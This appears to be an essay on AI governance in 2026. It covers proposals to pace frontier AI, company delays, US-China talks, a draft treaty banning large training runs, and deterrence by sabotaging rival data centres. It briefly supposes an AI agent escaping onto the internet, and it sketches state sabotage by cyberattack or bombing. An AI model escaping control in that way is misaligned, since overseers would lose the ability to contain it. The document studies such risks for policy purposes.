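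Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. An article in Lawfare argued instead that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from cooperating on safety and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

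How much a waiver matters depends on the kind of restraint. A company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone. It needs to talk to its rivals if it will slow down only when they do, and at least one leading company has taken that position. The Lawfare article quotes the company saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Restraint in a trust game depends on that sort of assurance, so the legal risk falls on the most useful conversations. But a broad exemption could protect agreements that raised prices and did nothing for safety. Guidance on what companies may discuss would avoid some of that danger.

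### The White House accord

On 29 September, little more than two weeks after the essay, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

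Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, saying the accord advocated steps similar to the evaluators he had proposed. Both descriptions are fair. The administration accepted a version of Amodei's proposal to check how companies work, the part of his plan that gave up least. None of the terms in these accounts limits how fast companies may improve their models.

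### What the United States and China agreed

The US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded this in a later essay, but neither government took up his call for a slower pace. Parekh described their first response as "Washington and Beijing pass."

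Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The declaration they issued there with Putin set no limits even on nuclear weapons, so the meeting is not evidence that they had become more willing to accept limits on a technology they valued.

Like the Cold War hotline, the incident channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it requires both sides to give up almost nothing. But governments might not use it, because a government would first have to learn what happened inside a private company and then admit it to its main rival. Soviet officials hid the truth about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk even from their own people. An AI agent that escaped onto the internet would be harder to hide, and the other country might need the warning within hours.

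Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping advanced chips from it. This makes sense if the chip controls give democracies time to be careful. But Chinese officials may think the United States is asking them to slow down while trying to make sure it wins. They had already objected to the controls at the first official AI dialogue in 2024.

### What did anyone give up?

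OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity risks, according to Berkowitz. Gibson dates a launch delay to early September. Anthropic made the clearest sacrifices. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and announced several voluntary measures that he described as experiments.

| Company's decision | What it postponed | For how long |
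|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slowed its work on Astra | A new flagship model | Over by mid-November, when an updated Astra came out |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model | The next generation of its models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic stopped using each new frontier model at once to help build stronger ones | Some research on future models | 14 days for each model |
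| Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | Sales of those models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and Parekh reports that more than 100 others are following. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, so Anthropic was acting on a danger it expected.

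A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in this industry because, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay could use up about half of its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader who thinks the risk is high enough slows down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Anthropic's behaviour fits that prediction, but it would also fit a company that wanted a reputation for caution and could tolerate a short delay.

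The 14-day wait gives up much less than it may appear to, because Anthropic can still use its previous model in the meantime. Suppose that a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did. The time lost is then

14 × (1 − 1/*k*) days

The 14-day wait sets the company back by fewer than five days if the new model makes research 50% faster, and by almost 13 if it makes research ten times as fast. The wait therefore has little effect in ordinary conditions and more when AI is speeding up its own development, which is what Amodei wants to prevent. But the delay can never exceed 14 days per model. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude remain once AI can fully improve itself, in which case the waits would add at most 12 weeks in total.

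Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after reading the new essay he changed the figure to 85. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the two weeks Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. It may also roughly measure how much one company's restraint depends on restraint by others. With the same concern about the danger, Amodei would accept two or three months if the law bound every frontier company, but only two weeks when Anthropic acts alone.

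### Did AI development slow down?

AI companies released new models in November despite the pledges. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, three weeks before Amodei's second essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to assess the company, and METR published its findings the same month. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

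That estimate was for October, before the delay to pretraining and the waiting period could have had much effect, so it does not show that those measures failed. But it indicates how much they would have to overcome. A company that doubled its speed and then stopped all work for six weeks would still make 77% more progress in a year than at its old speed. Anthropic did less than that, delaying one stage of training for one model.

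Investors do not seem to have expected a large loss either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A company's share price would normally fall if it were giving up a large part of its future profits, though a single morning is weak evidence, especially for a share that had been volatile.

The American government had also interrupted sales in June, with restrictions that, by Parekh's account, took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. It feared misuse, and it did not have to wait for China to impose similar restrictions. A government that rejects a general slowdown can evidently still impose losses on its own companies when it fears a particular danger.

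### A first stage, or a substitute?

A hopeful reading is that a restraint regime has to begin with steps like these. Nobody can enforce a limit without seeing what companies are doing, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any later promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint at moderate levels of risk lasts only if rivals can detect cheating quickly. The ozone treaty began with much weaker limits than it has now. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the September accord legal force.

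Amodei's second essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with mandatory tests and the power to block both releases and internal training. The law would also stop companies from training or deploying more capable models until their safety and security had improved to match, which is close to what Fudenberg and Koh mean by pacing.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's admission that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei compares evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example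 by staying in front also encourages its rivals to race.

Laboratory evidence gives the sceptics some support. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment broke most of their pledges when they did not know where the danger began, and AI companies do not know this either. But those players could not check or punish one another, while the companies have at least started to admit outsiders.

Even critics who welcome the November measures doubt that they are large enough. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show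 China that it is serious. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

The case that shared fear can outweigh the gains given up through restraint is more convincing for companies than for governments. Anthropic accepted a delay that could lose it customers and part of its lead, and at least one rival had delayed a model before that. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build. In his second essay, Amodei promised to extend the pretraining delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's safety and security by January. An extension would be harder than the first six weeks, because competitors would have had longer to catch up and shareholders would have less reason to think the delay was temporary.

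## Can an agreement reduce what its members give up?

Companies and governments gave up very little under the restraint they accepted in 2026. They would give up much more under a serious limit on AI, but the people who draft an agreement have some control over how much. The drafters can reduce the gains that fear has to outweigh by forbidding less, paying members to comply, or making sure that a member who breaks the rules gains nothing by it.

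An agreement can add a further term to the basic comparison between the disaster avoided and the value given up:

(*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ) × *L* + *T* > *V*

Here *T* is whatever the agreement adds to the reward for complying or to the cost of defecting. In the example of countries A and B, a mutual pause was stable only if a single builder would create a danger of at least 5%. If the agreement permits uses of AI that give each country 20 of the 50 points it would gain by building alone, a 3% danger is enough. Adding a 20-point penalty for building lowers the threshold to 1%. Under the ozone treaty, substitutes lowered *V* and the Multilateral Fund added to *T*.

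### A ban that leaves today's AI in use

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and would press every other country to join. Its main limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a system.

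| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Banned |
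| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in declared and monitored buildings |
| Running existing models | Free, though inspectors monitor large clusters |
| Self-driving cars, medical AI and similar uses | Exemptions possible, even above the main limit |

The draft lets people own small clusters of AI chips without supervision because large computations would take them so long. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

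The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They include it because better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on training. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, as they assume, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in about four years, and anyone could train it without telling an inspector. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

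Companies could keep their chips and go on selling the models they already have. A later agreement would therefore require less sacrifice than an earlier one, because the models it preserved would be more useful. But waiting is also risky, because the draft controls training far more tightly than use, and Scher and colleagues warn that this will not be enough once existing systems can do much of the work of AI research. METR's estimate that AI help was nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress suggests that this point may be close.

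The obvious difficulty is that the ban spares what companies sell now and forbids what they and their governments hope to have next. The United States would also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They reply that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade leaders who understood it, and that governments can begin with smaller steps. They describe six stages:

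1. The two governments make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, tell each other each year about their most important systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on its effects on jobs and the distribution of power.
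6. The world builds superintelligence, with safeguards in place.

The existing talks between Washington and Beijing have produced parts of the first two stages. Those stages require almost no sacrifice, and nearly all of the sacrifice comes at once in the fourth. Staging can therefore build trust and allow time for alarm to grow, but it does not reduce what members give up by halting.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, if a pause leaves both sides without superintelligence and with nothing in its place, a government that sees a 5% risk of disaster in racing will prefer the pause only if it thinks disaster is more than about 19 times as bad as victory is good. If specialised AI allowed under the exemptions supplied a fifth of the benefits of superintelligence, that figure would fall but stay well above 10. Leaders would therefore still have to be very afraid of disaster to accept a halt that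 might last decades.

The drafters also had to choose between letting members keep more and making the agreement more secure. Because members keep their chips, a member that decided to cheat openly could move fast. If everyone destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a member that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but members would lose the AI they use today. The draft instead makes leaving difficult. A member must give 12 months' notice, twice as long as the ABM, INF and Ottawa treaties required, and during that time hand over or disable its large clusters.

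### Sharing technology with the country behind

A leader could also share technology with its rival in return for the rival staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such an agreement in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not making bombs.

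In the model, two states can pay for AI research in each period. Research may produce a useful discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the last step to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. When only one state has a discovery, it keeps the whole benefit, and when both have it, they split the benefit equally.

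Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so its lead stays the same. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and accidents are less frequent because only one state is experimenting. If either state breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently.

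Whether this deal works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race even without a deal. If they are worth more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and the leader has to decide whether stopping it is worth sharing its technology. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is two discoveries, both accept the deal. When it is three or more, the leader has so little to fear from the laggard that it keeps its technology to itself. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the two won't agree to a deal whatever the gap.

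Surprisingly, high stakes can make the leader more willing to share. In the same example, when losing the race did only a quarter as much harm, the leader would not share at any distance, because it no longer feared a race enough.

It is hard to say where the United States and China stand. The Fudan scholars found that the two countries' best models differ in performance by less than 3%, which would make China too close to give up. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which could make the United States too confident to share.

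Sharing technology can sustain a deal where cash would fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race. Under a cash deal, the leader keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is too far behind to threaten it, and then has no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it happens, and a leader that expects that will stop paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin. Stafford and Trager also find some cases in which only cash works. The countries that received money under the ozone treaty could always have gone back to making CFCs, so their donors had a continuing reason to pay.

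The deal can survive even if one side cannot see what the other is doing. A laggard that did research in secret would have to fund it, could not openly use the results, and would risk an accident that gave it away. If the breakthrough is probably far off, or accidents are likely or severe, cheating is not worth it. If instead the leader could hide its discoveries, the two could agree that it will hand over one discovery after each set number of periods. This works for some intermediate rates and values of discovery, as long as any single discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. But an honest leader with a run of bad luck might have nothing to hand over, and the laggard would take that for cheating. The analysis treats these two kinds of secrecy separately, so it does not show that a deal could survive both at once.

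Stafford and Trager see the same bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build one within a decade. The superpowers then added guarantees of civilian nuclear technology. Critics reply that such help can also bring a country closer to a weapon, and some studies find that countries that received it were more likely to seek one. One of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Safe and dangerous uses would probably be harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, because the same general model can write hospital software or help design its own successor.

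A more basic weakness is that the leader still goes on to build the most dangerous system, even though the agreement removes the pressure of a close race and the laggard's accidents. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban on some research may be better for the most dangerous technologies. So the design does the least to prevent a shared catastrophe. It also requires little fear of one, but it does require a leader who is afraid of being overtaken and a laggard willing to let its rival win.

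### Using trade to get a deal

Peter Salib, writing with Simon Goldstein in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), expects China to reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. A limit on pace forbids less than a halt, since both countries could keep improving their AI at the agreed speed. Trade would continue as long as they complied.

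A penalty for building can deter a country, as fear can. The table shows how large the penalty would have to be to deter countries A and B if both faced the same one.

| Danger if one country builds | Penalty that keeps a mutual pause stable | Penalty that stops a country whose rival is building |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 50 points |
| 5% | None | 60 points |
| 2% | 30 points | 66 points |
| 0% | 50 points | 70 points |

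With a penalty of 50 points, a mutual pause is stable even between governments that see no danger. But those governments would have no reason to create such a penalty, because when they see a danger below about 0.8%, both would rather race than pause together. Someone more frightened would have to impose the agreement on them.

The penalty also has to threaten both sides. If only China faced it, the United States would still gain 30 points by building alone at a 2% danger, and China would know that. China has some power to punish the United States. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) describes how fear of trade disruption had led Washington to loosen its controls on chip exports. China's power is a serious objection to a plan in which the United States threatens and China obeys, but it may be an advantage in a deal that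 binds both, because each could punish the other for cheating.

Threats may also confirm the suspicion, already held by many Chinese, that the United States wants to contain China. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against it shared the aim of containing China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the author recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The best reply is to offer a deal that limits both countries equally and leaves China room to catch up, which would be hard to describe as containment. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think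 tank, argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust.

Whether Washington would accept equal terms may depend partly on how it judges China's abilities. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks that Americans who expect China to win if they slow down are misjudging what China can do. The original missile gap was a Soviet lead that Americans feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist. Parrack likewise argues that America's advantage is its computing power, not a few months of research, so it may lose little by slowing down. He considers ways this could fail, including a collapse of export controls. If he is right, America could slow down and still stay ahead, but Salib expects China to refuse a permanent American lead.

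The threat must also be believable. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the United States could bargain with its technology controls or enforce them strictly, but will more likely do something in between. A government that trades its chip controls for other concessions cannot also use them to enforce a limit on AI.

Pressure therefore lets a government comply even if it thinks the danger is small, but the government applying the pressure has to be alarmed enough to risk a trade war over AI and then accept the same limit itself. In September the US Treasury was still saying that America could not pause.

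### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) do not think a voluntary moratorium would hold. They say armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and they expect states to break their promises unless threatened with force. They would rely instead on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded.

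The rivals would begin with spying. They could then secretly damage a training run, attack a data centre's cooling or power through the internet, and, as a last resort, bomb it. The authors believe this situation is already the default, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers it a possible default, and points out that it could stall AI progress without any international cooperation.

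The risk of sabotage can make racing unattractive even when sabotage is not certain. Suppose a finished superintelligence is worth 50 points to a state and the project to build it costs 20 points. If rivals have a better than 60% chance of stopping the project before it succeeds, it is not worth starting, even for a state that sees no danger in AI.

States would remain free to build and use any AI that their rivals could tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections that distinguish ordinary services from threatening projects, to protect the ordinary services from attack. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections without revealing secrets. They also want states to explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and to put large data centres far from cities.

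The plan could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that sabotage risks military escalation, and that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hardening a project would be slow and expensive. Putting a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the ABM Treaty stopped the superpowers from building nationwide missile defences. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the United States left the treaty once defences began to look workable.

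A rival may also not know when to attack. AI improves in many steps, and the rival would have to decide in time which one was intolerable. Players in the laboratory games, who did not have to risk a war, had the same trouble with a danger whose threshold they could not see.

Scher and colleagues include a version of the same threat in their treaty, but set rules for its use. Members could disable a forbidden project by cyberattack or military force, normally after sanctions and diplomacy had failed. They would have to say publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules might make a strike easier to recognise as limited, though a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise.

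Deterrence by sabotage requires each government to fear what its rival would do with superintelligence, but not to fear losing control of AI. Fear of a rival usually encourages racing, but here it gives each side a reason to stop the other. The fear has to be very strong, because a government that expects AI to bring only ordinary commercial advantages will not attack a nuclear power's data centres, and its rival will know that.

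### What verification adds

Two governments can both want restraint and still race, because each fears that the other will cheat. Verification addresses that fear. In the version of the trust game where a government that is left behind loses 260 points, A holds back only if it is more than 83% sure that B will comply. If A thinks B only 60% likely to comply, it builds. But if inspectors have a better than 70% chance of catching B early enough for A to start building too, A does better to hold back, even though it still thinks B only 60% likely to comply.

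Inspection can also remove the incentive to cheat. If the danger is 2%, a country that builds alone expects to gain 30 points, but if its rival catches it and starts building too, the cheater loses 14. Cheating leaves a country worse off on average once the chance of being caught in time exceeds about 68%.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could probably verify many agreements at short notice if they were determined enough. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. One promising method is to let a group of perhaps 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part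 in a large training run.

Most of the other methods still needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. An accident could frighten governments within days, and they would then have to rely on whatever methods were ready. Until better ones exist, the main substitute is to let foreign inspectors into the buildings, which adds slightly to what members give up because they lose some secrecy.
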